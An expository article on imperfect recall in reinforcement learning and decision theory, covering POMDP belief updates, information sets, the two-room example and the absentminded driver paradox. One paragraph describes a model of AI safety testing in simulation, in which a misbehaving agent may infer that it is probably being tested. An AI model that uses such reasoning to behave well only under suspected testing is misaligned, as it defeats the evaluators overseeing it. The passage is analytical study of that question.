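# Imperfect recall in reinforcement learning and decision theory: how forgetting ties an agent's beliefs about its current state to its own decisions

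## What states, memory and imperfect recall are

An agent has imperfect recall if at some point it lacks information it once had, including information about its own past actions. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in game theory in 1953. The term also applies to much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, because engineers often train agents that respond to their current sensor readings and store nothing. Such agents are hard to handle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because they have to infer where they are partly from what they would have done on the way there.

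A delivery robot's route has two stretches of blank corridor, one after the other. Its camera shows the same picture in both, and it keeps no log. At each stretch it can drive on or turn off through a side door, and if it turns off at the first, it never reaches the second. If the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is to turn off whenever it sees blank corridor, then when the camera shows blank corridor it must be at the first stretch, because it could not have reached the second. If its policy is to drive on, it could be at either. The picture is the same in both cases, so the difference in what the robot should believe comes entirely from its policy. If it then uses that belief to judge the policy, its reasoning is nearly circular, because the belief already depends on the policy.

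### The exchange of 2015

In *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous forum user IAFF-User-111 (2015) shared a draft that tried to connect reinforcement learning to UDT, a fairly new theory of rational choice. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments, and his answer depended on how three such theories differ.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it causes and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, even where the act would be good evidence about it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent judges an act by how well things will probably go given that it acts this way, so it can favour an act that accompanies good outcomes without causing them. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent selects the policy with the highest expected value as calculated before the run begins. It then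 does what that policy prescribes for its present observation, without first using the observation to revise its view of which situation it is in.

Christiano argued that EDT, CDT and UDT lead to the same choices in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy is connected to the environment only through the agent's actions. Learning that the agent follows a certain policy then supports the same predictions as making it follow that policy, so EDT and CDT agree. What the agent would do after some observation matters only in the runs where it makes that observation. It therefore loses nothing by waiting until then to decide, so UDT agrees as well. The theories can differ only when there is a correlation that does not pass through the agent's own actions, for instance with the choices or beliefs of another agent.

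Then he added, "One candidate is forgetfulness." An agent that keeps no record of its past states makes decisions that shape both its future and its beliefs about which state it is in now. He offered this as a brief guess, without an example, and remarked that direct policy search seemed to be the only algorithm in use for such agents. IAFF-User-111 objected to the first part of the argument because the draft's model was a probability distribution over whole trajectories given a policy, and such a distribution can contain correlations that no causal chain explains. Christiano conceded the point. Forgetting is therefore one of several ways in which the theories might differ, though it is unusually easy to set up because it requires only a missing log and no second agent. Whether forgetting makes the theories differ is harder to settle than the comment suggests.

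### States, observations and histories

The "ordinary setting" in that exchange is the Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent also receives a numerical reward, and it aims to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy gives the probability of each action for each thing the agent can observe or remember. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy.

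In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent does not see the state. It gets an observation, and several states may produce the same one, as the two stretches of corridor do. What it has to go on is its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far: (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). Histories grow without limit, and the standard remedy is to boil them down to a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the rule for keeping it up to date:

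bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Z(oₜ₊₁ | s′, aₜ) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under the action aₜ, and Z is the probability of the new observation in s′. The agent uses its old belief and T to predict the probability of each new state, multiplies each prediction by Z, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor reports the correct room 85 per cent of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability that the object is in the left room from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

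An agent with an accurate belief state can discard its history without lowering the best value it can achieve, because that value depends only on the belief. If it also discards the belief, it cannot apply the update rule, because it has kept neither bₜ, which carries everything learned earlier, nor aₜ, the action it actually took. An agent with a memoryless policy is in this position, since the policy depends only on the current observation.

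### Trees and information sets

Game theorists represent the same kind of problem as a decision tree. The root is the start of the run, and each leaf is a complete run with a payoff. At each branching point, either the agent picks the next branch or chance picks it with known probabilities. An information set is a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts, so its policy must use the same action probabilities at all of them. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the agent guesses how a flipped coin landed and earns 1 if it is correct. If the agent has not seen the coin, its two decision points form a single information set and every policy earns 0.5 on average. Seeing the coin splits the information set in two, and the agent can then earn 1.

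To turn a POMDP into a tree, we write out every way it can unfold. The robot's tree starts at the first stretch of corridor, where the observation is "blank". Turning off ends the run. Driving on leads to the second stretch, where the observation is "blank" again and either action ends the run. The tree therefore has two decision points and three leaves. Decision points that the robot cannot tell apart belong to the same information set. A robot that stores its history has (blank) at the first and (blank, on, blank) at the second, so each is its own information set. A robot with a memoryless policy has "blank" at both, so both belong to one information set. The two robots have the same building, camera and tree branches, and differ only in how their decision points are grouped.

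Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define perfect recall using the agent's "experience" at a decision point. This is the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took there, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if all decision points in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise, it has imperfect recall.

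By this definition, the agent that has not seen the coin has perfect recall, because it has the same (empty) past at both of its decision points and has forgotten nothing. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using imperfect information for what the agent never observed and imperfect recall for what it observed and later forgot. The memoryless robot has imperfect recall because its single information set contains one point with the experience (blank) and another with the experience (blank, on, blank).

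### Three ways to forget

Piccione and Rubinstein open their paper with three small decision trees, each showing a single kind of memory loss. The examples here adapt those trees to a robot.

| What the agent loses | Example | Experiences that share an information set |
|---|---|---|
| A chance event | The robot sees a red or a green lamp, drives on, and at the next door no longer has the colour | (red, on, door) and (green, on, door) |
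| Its own move | The robot turns left or right at a fork, and at the door where both ways meet it no longer has the turn | (fork, left, door) and (fork, right, door) |
| Whether it has moved at all | The robot drives on from one blank stretch into another that looks the same | (blank) and (blank, on, blank) |

The last of these is absentmindedness. A problem exhibits it if two decision points on the same path lie in one information set, so the agent can reach that set twice in a run without knowing it. A well-known example is a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart.

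A robot that has forgotten the lamp's colour still knows how far along it is, whereas the absentminded robot does not. A step counter would give the absentminded robot this information but would not help the other robot recall the colour. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that every player knows how many actions the players have taken so far, which rules out absentmindedness but allows the other two kinds of forgetting. Berker and colleagues also limit their results to problems without absentmindedness. Much of the current mathematics of imperfect recall therefore concerns agents that have forgotten facts but still know their place in the sequence, and its results cannot be assumed to hold for the absentminded robot.

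The three kinds of loss roughly match three parts of perfect recall. Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, showed that the condition can be split into parts, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, list three, each independent of the others: a player remembers its own earlier actions, it retains whatever it once knew, and the situations in which it has to act have a clear order of before and after. The fork example violates the first condition and the lamp example violates the second. Absentmindedness violates the third, but so does a milder case. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen first on some days and the hall first on others, and cannot tell in either room which kind of day it is. It never enters the same information set twice in a run, but when it is in the kitchen it does not know whether it has already been in the hall.

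Absentmindedness also complicates the meaning of "state". In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the classical foundation for maximising expected utility, a state is a scenario that holds independently of what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that "being at the second intersection" is not a state in this sense, because the driver gets there only by driving past the first. States in reinforcement learning often depend on earlier actions too, but this causes no trouble as long as the agent has a record of those actions and can treat them as settled facts.

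### Memory as a matter of design

Kuhn's original definition of a game tree excluded absentmindedness, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger still hold that a tree without perfect recall in a sense "does not properly capture rational behavior". This objection is weaker for an artificial agent, whose forgetting is more naturally a limit of its design than an error of reasoning. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, "Perfect recall is a property of the architecture, not of the task." A recurrent network, which passes an internal summary from one step to the next, has perfect recall if its capacity is large enough. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has it until the run exceeds its context window. A feedforward network that receives only the current observation does not have it.

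His example is a corridor of four cells in which the agent senses only whether there is a wall directly to its left or right, so the two middle cells look alike. An agent with memory can tell them apart by counting its steps, but a feedforward agent can't, so for it the two cells form one information set. He concludes that an engineer who chooses between the two kinds of network also chooses which game the agent plays. Unrolling a POMDP with full histories always gives a tree with perfect recall, and the imperfect recall comes from the memoryless policy.

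Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, reach a similar view from economics. Kuhn had explained perfect recall by saying that the rules of the game allow each player to remember what he knew and did. They reply that rules can hardly stop anyone from remembering, because memory belongs to the player. They therefore separate the stream of messages a player receives under the rules from the part he retains. In the absentminded driver problem, this stream contains enough information to tell the two exits apart. At the first exit it is one message, "you are at a crossing", and at the second it is that message, his decision to drive on, and the message again. He confuses the exits only if his memory holds just the latest message, which is all the memory a feedforward network has.

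*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that depend only on the current state as an extreme form of imperfect recall. Such policies are standard in Markov decision processes and do no harm there, because an agent that sees the full state doesn't need to infer where it is. The robot has a problem only because its state is hidden and it also lacks a record of what came before.

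Engineers might leave the record out to make a policy easier to find or to protect private information. Finding the best history-dependent policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for it, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) searches among memoryless policies instead. The loss in value can be modest. An earlier method that the paper reviews came within 20 per cent of the optimal value on 60 per cent of a large set of test problems. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) want agents that forget on purpose. A buyer could let a language model inspect a secret before paying for it, with secure hardware guaranteeing that the model deletes the secret if the deal falls through. Tewolde and colleagues mention a medical system that screens possible blood donors and must erase what it learned about those it turns down.

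They also model safety tests in simulation, which work only if the agent cannot tell whether it is in a test or whether it has been through one before. In their model, the tester may run the simulation several times in a row and releases the agent only if it behaves well each time. The simulated and real occasions all belong to one information set. An agent whose policy is to misbehave will rarely pass a test, so when it faces the scenario, it has more reason than a well-behaved agent to think it is in a simulation.

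## How forgetting ties beliefs about the current state to the policy

In his reply to IAFF-User-111, Christiano claimed that if an agent keeps no record of its past states, its decisions affect its beliefs about which state it is in now. Bayes' rule makes this precise. The policy enters the agent's belief calculation in every POMDP, but it cancels out if the agent has a full record of its observations and actions. It usually remains if the agent has lost part of that record.

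### With a full record, the policy cancels

Suppose an agent has made one move. It started in a hidden state s₀, observed o₀, took action a₀, arrived in a hidden state s₁ and observed o₁. Let μ₀(s₀) be the probability of starting in s₀, and let each observation depend only on the current state. The probability of the whole sequence is

μ₀(s₀) × P(o₀ | s₀) × π(a₀ | o₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(o₁ | s₁)

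where π(a₀ | o₀) is the probability that the policy picks a₀ after o₀, and T is the probability of moving from s₀ to s₁ under a₀.

The agent knows o₀, a₀ and o₁ and wants the probability of s₁. It adds up this product over all possible starting states, then divides by the same sum taken over all possible values of both s₀ and s₁. The factor π(a₀ | o₀) is identical in every term, because the agent chose its action after seeing o₀ and without seeing s₀. It therefore cancels, which leaves

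P(s₁ | o₀, a₀, o₁) ∝ P(o₁ | s₁) × Σ T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) P(o₀ | s₀) μ₀(s₀), summed over s₀

Each further step adds another policy factor, π(aₖ | hₖ), where hₖ is the history up to that point. These factors also depend only on the record, so they cancel too. The argument requires only that the policy gives the recorded history a nonzero probability.

So the belief depends on which action the agent took, but not on how likely the agent was to take it. If a robot's log records a left turn at a fork, the robot is in the left-hand passage, whether its policy is to turn left 90% of the time or 10%.

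Control theorists call this property strategy independence. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) lists it among the properties that let engineers plan with belief states. *Lecture Summary* (Gupta and Murray) gives the condition for it, which is that there is a single controller that never forgets its past measurements and actions. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the result to a case where the engineer has only a model of the system. Given the full history, the joint distribution of the model's state and the real system's state also does not depend on the control strategy.

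Dynamic programming, the standard method for solving such problems, works backwards from the end of the run, choosing the last action first. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that this depends on strategy independence. If the value of an action at two o'clock depended on the policy for one o'clock, the planner could not choose the later action first. With strategy independence, the planner can pick the best action for each possible belief without comparing whole policies.

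### Without the record, it stays

Suppose the robot that forgets the colour of a lamp can choose, when it sees the lamp, between stopping and driving on to a door. Red and green are equally likely, and the robot drives on with probability r after red and g after green. At the door it has forgotten the colour, so it can't distinguish the history (red, on, door), which has probability r/2, from (green, on, door), which has probability g/2. Its belief that the lamp was red is therefore r/(r + g). If it always drives on, this belief is 1/2. If it always drives on after green but does so one time in five after red, the belief is 1/6. A robot with its log intact would be certain of the colour under either policy.

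The same reasoning works in general. Let bₕ(s) be the belief in state s that the agent would have if it still had the history h. When it has forgotten h and sees only o, its belief is an average over everything that might have happened:

P(s | o) = Σ P(h | π) bₕ(s) / Σ P(h | π), summed over all histories h that end in o

By the cancellation argument, none of the beliefs bₕ depends on the policy, but the weights P(h | π) do, because each weight contains the policy factors for its own history (r for the red lamp, g for the green one). These factors differ between histories, so they do not cancel.

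This formula assumes that at most one of the confusable histories can occur in a run, as when the agent has a clock. An absentminded agent can pass through several of them in one run, and theorists disagree about how it should weigh them.

For an agent with a clock and a memoryless policy, *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* gives a form of the rule that avoids listing histories:

Pₜ(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) × μₜ(s)

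μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) P(o | s) πₜ(a | o) T(s′ | s, a), summed over s, o and a

Here μₜ(s) is the probability that the environment is in state s at time t if the agent follows its policy. The agent's belief in s is proportional to P(o | s), the probability of observing o in s, times μₜ(s). P(o | s) does not depend on the policy, so the policy affects the belief only through μₜ. Changing the policy at one step changes μ at every later step, and therefore the value of actions at those steps, even though the environment's dynamics stay the same.

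Most real agents have some memory, such as the last four camera frames or a step counter. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* covers any finite memory z that the agent updates by a fixed rule, z′ = φ(z, o′, a). The quantity to track is ξₜ(s, z), the joint probability of the environment's state and the memory's content:

ξₜ₊₁(s′, z′) = Σ ξₜ(s, z) π(a | z) P(s′, o′ | s, a), summed over all s, z, a and o′ for which φ(z, o′, a) = z′

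The agent's belief that the state is s when its memory contains z is ξ(s, z) divided by the total of ξ(·, z) over all states. If only one earlier memory and one action can lead to z′, as when the memory stores the whole history, every term in the sum for ξ(s′, z′) has the same factor π(a | z), which cancels in the division. When two different pasts can lead to the same memory content, the policy factors generally do not cancel.

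Sinha and Mahajan point out that finding the best policy for such an agent is a decentralised control problem, even though there is only one decision maker. Decentralised control is the study of several controllers that run one system with different information. The robot at the lamp and the same robot at the door are like two employees who cannot communicate, and each has to know the other's standing instructions to interpret its own situation. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar idea from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members have the same interests and act at different times.

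### Two rooms that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions and two rooms that look the same to the agent, in which the effect is as strong as it can be.

| | In room 1 | In room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | earns R, moves to room 2 | loses R, stays in room 2 |
| Action B | loses R, stays in room 1 | earns R, moves to room 1 |

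Playing A puts the agent in room 2 and playing B puts it in room 1, whichever room it starts in. Its location would therefore show which action it played last, but the agent cannot observe its location.

Suppose the agent has no memory and plays A with probability q every time. From the second step on, the probability that it is in room 2 is the probability that its last action was A, which is q. Singh and colleagues define an agent's belief given an observation by the long-run share of time it spends in each state, which for room 2 is also q.

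The average reward follows easily. The agent earns R whenever its action differs from the previous one, which happens with probability 2q(1 - q), and loses R whenever it repeats itself. So the average reward per step is

R × 2q(1 - q) - R × [1 - 2q(1 - q)] = -R(2q - 1)²

The agent loses R per step if it always plays the same action, and 0.36R per step if q is 0.8. It does best at q = 1/2, where it breaks even.

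Suppose q is 0.8 and the agent is choosing its current action. It believes with probability 0.8 that it is in room 2, so action A earns R with probability 0.2 and loses R with probability 0.8, an average loss of 0.6R. Action B gains 0.6R on average. B also does better at the next step, because it leaves the agent in room 1, where its usual policy gains 0.6R on average, while A leaves it in room 2, where that policy loses 0.6R. The current choice has no effect after that, because the next action alone determines which room follows, so B is clearly better.

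If the agent takes this as a reason to always play B, q becomes 0 and it must believe it is in room 1, where A is better. If it then switches to always playing A, q becomes 1 and it must believe it is in room 2, where B is better. Each new policy leads to a belief that favors the other action, so the agent keeps switching. Both policies lose R per step, which is worse than the initial loss of 0.36R.

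At q = 0.8, switching to B at a single step, with the policy unchanged at every other step, would increase the expected reward. This doesn't imply that always playing B would increase it, because the belief that made B attractive came from a policy that mostly plays A.

The reversal stops only at q = 1/2, where the agent thinks both rooms are equally likely and both actions have an expected reward of zero. This is the only self-consistent policy in the example, and also the best memoryless one. An agent at q = 1/2 has no reason to leave, but one that keeps switching to its best reply will not settle there unless it starts there. At q = 0.51, for example, the best reply is already to play B every time.

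With a little memory, the agent can alternate A and B and earn R at every step after at most one initial loss. Singh and colleagues note that this requires remembering the elapsed time, though remembering whether the step is odd or even would be enough. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that can see which room it is in earns a total of 10R, and one that alternates without seeing the room earns at least 8R. Tossing a coin earns zero on average, and repeating one action earns -8R at best. Since R can be arbitrarily large, the loss from confusing just two states has no upper limit.

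### Three ways a decision can affect a belief

The claim that an agent's decisions affect its beliefs about where it is can mean several things, which are easily confused. One is ordinary causation, as when the robot is at the second stretch of corridor because it drove on at the first. Such causation occurs in almost any task with more than one step and does not depend on forgetting.

An agent's choice can also be evidence about its current state, even though it has no effect on the past. If the robot in the blank corridor always does the same thing on seeing "blank" and is about to turn out of the corridor, it can infer that it is at the first stretch, because otherwise it would have turned out earlier.

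This inference requires absentmindedness, at least when the agent knows its own policy. The lamp robot is not absentminded, and different parts of its policy govern its actions at the lamp and at the door. Its belief that the lamp was red remains r/(r + g) whatever it decides to do at the door. If the robot did not know its own policy, an inclination to act a certain way at the door might be a clue to how its designers built it, and so to what it did at the lamp. But this would require uncertainty about its policy as well as forgetting.

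Even when an agent is absentminded, its evidence about its current state comes from its policy, not from the individual action it draws. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that an absentminded agent randomises afresh each time it reaches the same information set. In the two rooms, an agent that knows q is 1/2 and draws A learns nothing about its previous draw, so it should still think both rooms equally likely. If it discovered that q was 0.9, it should raise its probability of being in room 2 to 0.9. Causal and evidential decision theory differ on whether an agent should count such evidence when it chooses.

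With imperfect recall, an agent's policy and its beliefs about the current state can depend on each other. The policy produces the belief, and the agent uses the belief to judge the policy, so a solution must satisfy both requirements at once, which makes it a fixed point. With perfect recall, the agent can compute its belief from the record before choosing an action. Piccione and Rubinstein describe its beliefs in that case as independent of the choices of its "previous selves".

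Plain forgetting is enough to make beliefs and policy depend on each other, but the dependence then involves more than one information set. A robot that forgets which way it turned at a fork needs to know its policy at the fork to form a belief at the next door, and it needs to know what it will do at the door to choose well at the fork. Similarly, if the cleaning robot that starts in the kitchen on half of all days and in the hall on the rest can either carry on or stop for the day in each room, what it should believe in one room depends on what it does in the other. Piccione and Rubinstein work out the beliefs in a decision tree of this shape. If the robot carries on in both rooms, then on finding itself in the kitchen it should think both kinds of day equally likely. If it carries on in the kitchen but stops in the hall, then in the kitchen it can be certain that this is a kitchen-first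 day.

When an agent is absentminded, its belief about where it is within an information set depends on the action probabilities it chooses at that same set. In the two-room example, q determines the belief that the agent uses to evaluate q, so the agent cannot change one while holding the other fixed. Giving the agent a clock removes this circularity, even if it still forgets its actions, because its policy can then have a separate probability qₜ for each step. The probability it assigns to being in room 2 at step t is qₜ₋₁, the probability with which it played A one step earlier. This belief still depends on the policy, but only through the previous step's probability, so changing qₜ does not affect it.

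### When forgetting does no harm

Forgetting can make the agent's beliefs depend on its policy and can lower the reward the agent can earn, but the two effects do not always occur together.

Neither happens if the current observation reveals the state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. P(s | o) is then 1 for the true state and 0 for all others, whatever μₜ is. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* notes that the state distribution then does not affect policy improvement.

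If the agent's actions don't affect which states it reaches, T(s′ | s, a) is the same for every action. Since πₜ(a | o) sums to 1 over all actions, the policy disappears from the formula for μₜ₊₁. For example, if someone betting on tomorrow's weather forgets yesterday's barometer reading, their belief about the weather doesn't depend on their betting policy, but they may still bet worse than someone who remembers the reading. Likewise, if the lamp robot has no option to stop, its belief at the door is always 1/2, but it will often choose wrongly if the right action there depends on the colour.

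Conversely, the belief can depend on the policy without doing any harm, if the lost information has no bearing on future reward. Sinha and Mahajan state two conditions that together guarantee this. The memory must be as good as the full history for predicting the next reward, for each possible action, and for predicting the memory's own next content. When both conditions hold, they call the memory an information state, and the best policy based on it yields as much reward as the best policy based on the full history.

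Suppose a robot on a straight track cannot tell whether it is to the left or the right of its charger. It knows its distance from the charger and can only move towards or away from it, and the two sides are alike in every way that affects reward. Which side the robot believes it is on may well depend on its policy, but that belief doesn't help it choose an action. *Introduction*, a set of teaching notes on POMDPs, gives a more practical example. An operator runs a machine that gradually wears out, and can find out its condition only by stopping to inspect it, after which they may repair or replace it. They need to remember only the condition in which they left the machine after the last inspection and the time since then, and can forget everything earlier.

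Engineers often use a fixed window of recent observations and actions as a compact memory. Such a window does not satisfy these conditions in general, because something that happened just before it begins may still matter.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove a more limited result for agents that forget but are never absentminded. Suppose that whenever the agent confuses two histories that first diverge at a chance event, it passed through the same information sets in both. Then a policy is optimal at the outset exactly when the agent, free to revise all its remaining decisions along the way, never finds a better plan. The fork robot meets this condition because it confuses only histories that diverge at its own choice of turn. Its belief at the door depends on its policy, but this gives it no reason to abandon a plan that was optimal at the start.

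The lamp robot does not meet the condition, because one of its histories passes through "red" and the other through "green". Piccione and Rubinstein give payoffs for a tree of this kind that make it best to stop after one colour, and to drive on after the other and turn right at the door. When the agent sees the colour at which it should stop, it would prefer to drive on and turn left. But it will have forgotten the colour by the time it reaches the door, so any rule that has it turn left there also applies after the other colour.

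## The absentminded driver

An absentminded agent can want to abandon its best plan even when no chance events occur along the way. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with a man in a bar planning his drive home. He must leave the motorway at the second intersection to get home, for a payoff of 4. Leaving at the first takes him into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this before he sets out.

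Apart from the payoffs, this is the problem of the robot with two identical stretches of corridor.

### Planning without dice

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He can plan to exit whenever he sees an intersection, which is worth 0, or to continue whenever he sees one, which is worth 1. He plans to continue because it is worth more. Neither plan gets him home, because he would have to act differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart.

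Then he reaches an intersection. His plan takes him past both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting gives him 0 if this is the first and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2. Continuing to the motel gives him 1. He now wants to exit, although his preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

Deciding to exit also gives him a reason to change his mind. If he always exits, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue. He therefore keeps switching between exiting and continuing, like the agent in the two rooms.

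Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his information or tastes change. The second is that he should always choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given his beliefs at the time. The two principles never conflict if he has perfect recall.

### Planning with dice

Randomising helps the driver, because separate draws at the two intersections can come out differently. If he tosses a coin at each one, his expected payoff is 1.25, better than either deterministic plan. In general, if he continues with probability p, he exits at the first intersection with probability 1 - p, gets home with probability p(1 - p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The ex ante value of his policy is therefore

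0 × (1 - p) + 4 × p(1 - p) + 1 × p² = 4p - 3p²

This peaks at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

The driver reaches the first intersection once on every trip and the second with probability p. Over many trips, the first would account for a share 1/(1 + p) of his arrivals. Piccione and Rubinstein use this share as the probability he should assign, when he sees an intersection, to being at the first one. With p = 2/3, this probability is 0.6. This is the thirding rule, which makes the probability of being at a place proportional to the expected number of visits to it. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on this rule, while Piccione and Rubinstein think it also arises under the halving rule.

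Now let him reconsider. He keeps the belief of 0.6 and asks which probability of continuing, p′, would be best from here on. If he is at the first intersection, p′ will apply at both, and he can expect 4p′ - 3p′². If he is at the second, he can expect 4(1 - p′) + p′, or 4 - 3p′. Altogether he expects

0.6 × (4p′ - 3p′²) + 0.4 × (4 - 3p′)

His original policy of 2/3 scores 1.6 on this measure. The best choice is p′ = 1/3, which scores 1.8, so he wants to exit twice as often as he planned. Yet the ex ante value of p′ = 1/3 is only 1.

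This frozen-belief test holds the belief produced by the old policy fixed while the driver changes the policy. If he believes with probability α that he is at the first intersection, the best new probability is (7α - 3)/(6α). Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) turns this into 2/3 - p/2. If he starts at 2/3 and keeps reconsidering, he moves to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and converges to 4/9, the only value of p that passes the test. Unlike the agent in the two rooms, the driver settles on a policy, but its ex ante value is about 1.19 instead of 1.33.

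The driver would keep the policy of 2/3 only if he were certain that he was at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call that belief unreasonable, since he often reaches the second intersection under this policy.

### What the driver controls

The frozen-belief test assumes that the driver's change of mind applies to later intersections but not to earlier ones. When he considers switching from 2/3 to 1/3, he supposes that he will also use 1/3 at the next intersection, if there is one, but that he used 2/3 at the previous intersection, if there was one. This is odd because he would have had exactly the same information and reasons at the previous intersection.

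In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reject the test and conclude that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". They argue that when the driver is at an intersection, he can determine his action only there, not at the other intersection. They add that whatever reasoning is right at one intersection must also be right at the other, and that the driver knows this. He can coordinate the two actions only before he sets out.

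The right question on this view is whether a one-time deviation would help, with the policy held fixed at the other intersection. Suppose that policy is p = 2/3. If the driver exits now, he gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5

If he continues, and this is the first intersection, he will reach the second, where he exits for 4 with probability 1/3 and drives on for 1 with probability 2/3. That is worth 2 on average. If this is already the second, continuing gives him 1:

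0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Any other mixture would be just as good now, but the same reasoning must apply at both intersections, and only at 2/3 is his action here consistent with his expectation about the other intersection. If he generally continued more often than that, exiting would be the better action, and if he continued less often, continuing would be.

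| Policy p | Ex ante value | Belief in first intersection | Best new p′ with belief frozen | Exiting now only | Continuing now only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 0.69 | 4/9 | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1/6 | 2 | 1 |

Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their own paper, where they thank Robert Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. They also prove that an ex ante optimal policy always passes the one-time deviation test. Board constructs a counterexample in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, but only by dropping the usual assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set.

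The objection does less to resolve the paradox if the driver cannot randomise. As the bottom row of the table shows, if he always continues, exiting once has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing, whatever he assumes about changing his behaviour elsewhere. If he always exits, continuing once would get him home. So both deterministic plans fail the one-time deviation test. Aumann and colleagues suggested that the deterministic case was not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, and thought that the paradox appears there in full strength. They argued that rational choice is always choice from a given set of options, and that it's not obvious this set must include a randomising device.

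### Is a change of mind a single event?

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the driver should choose p = 2/3 if he can commit to it in the bar, but they dispute that there is only one correct way to reason on the road. He may take his behaviour at the other intersection as given, or he may expect that he would behave there as he decides to behave now. They think both assumptions have some intuitive appeal and neither is "universally valid".

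Piccione and Rubinstein's position drew enough responses to fill a symposium in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, which closed with their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Aumann and colleagues had said the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control his action at an intersection where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what process convinces him that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

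Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a new version of the problem. The driver has a program that computes the rational policy from the payoffs, and he runs it at each intersection. Once it has produced its answer, he can type Y to keep its policy or N to replace the program with one that continues with a stated probability p* at this and every later intersection. Suppose that the program's answer is 2/3 and that he believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Given his belief of 0.6 that he is at the first intersection, typing N has the higher expected payoff for every p* between 0 and 2/3, even though it seems that a rational driver should always type Y, since the program has already worked out the rational policy. Only when the program answers 4/9 is there no p* that makes typing N better. Piccione and Rubinstein add that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. One example is the one-time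 deviation test, since at 4/9 continuing is worth 2.15 and exiting 1.23.

Whether the driver should type N depends on how often he gets the offer. Suppose p* is 1/3 and he gets the offer only once per trip, at an intersection picked in advance by a coin toss. If the coin picked the first intersection, accepting lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. If it picked the second, accepting raises his expected payoff there from 2 to 3, but he reaches it only two times in three. A policy of accepting therefore raises his ex ante value from 4/3 to 3/2, and 0.6 is the right belief to use. But if he gets the offer at every intersection, a driver with this policy always accepts at the first, so his ex ante value is 1. In that case the belief of 0.6 rests on the false premise that he would have refused earlier.

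The frozen-belief test is therefore sound for a driver who has a single chance to revise the policy. In the original story, where he faces the same situation with the same reasons at each intersection, Aumann and colleagues have the stronger argument. But their answer requires him to assume that he can deviate just once and that doing so tells him nothing about his other choice, which an evidential decision theorist would not accept.

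### Other responses in the symposium

Several contributors reached 2/3 by describing differently who decides, or when. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) blames the paradox on a faulty model and holds that no information set should contain two decision points on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Chance decides which of them acts at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the car gets there. Each agent acts at most once, so neither is absentminded.

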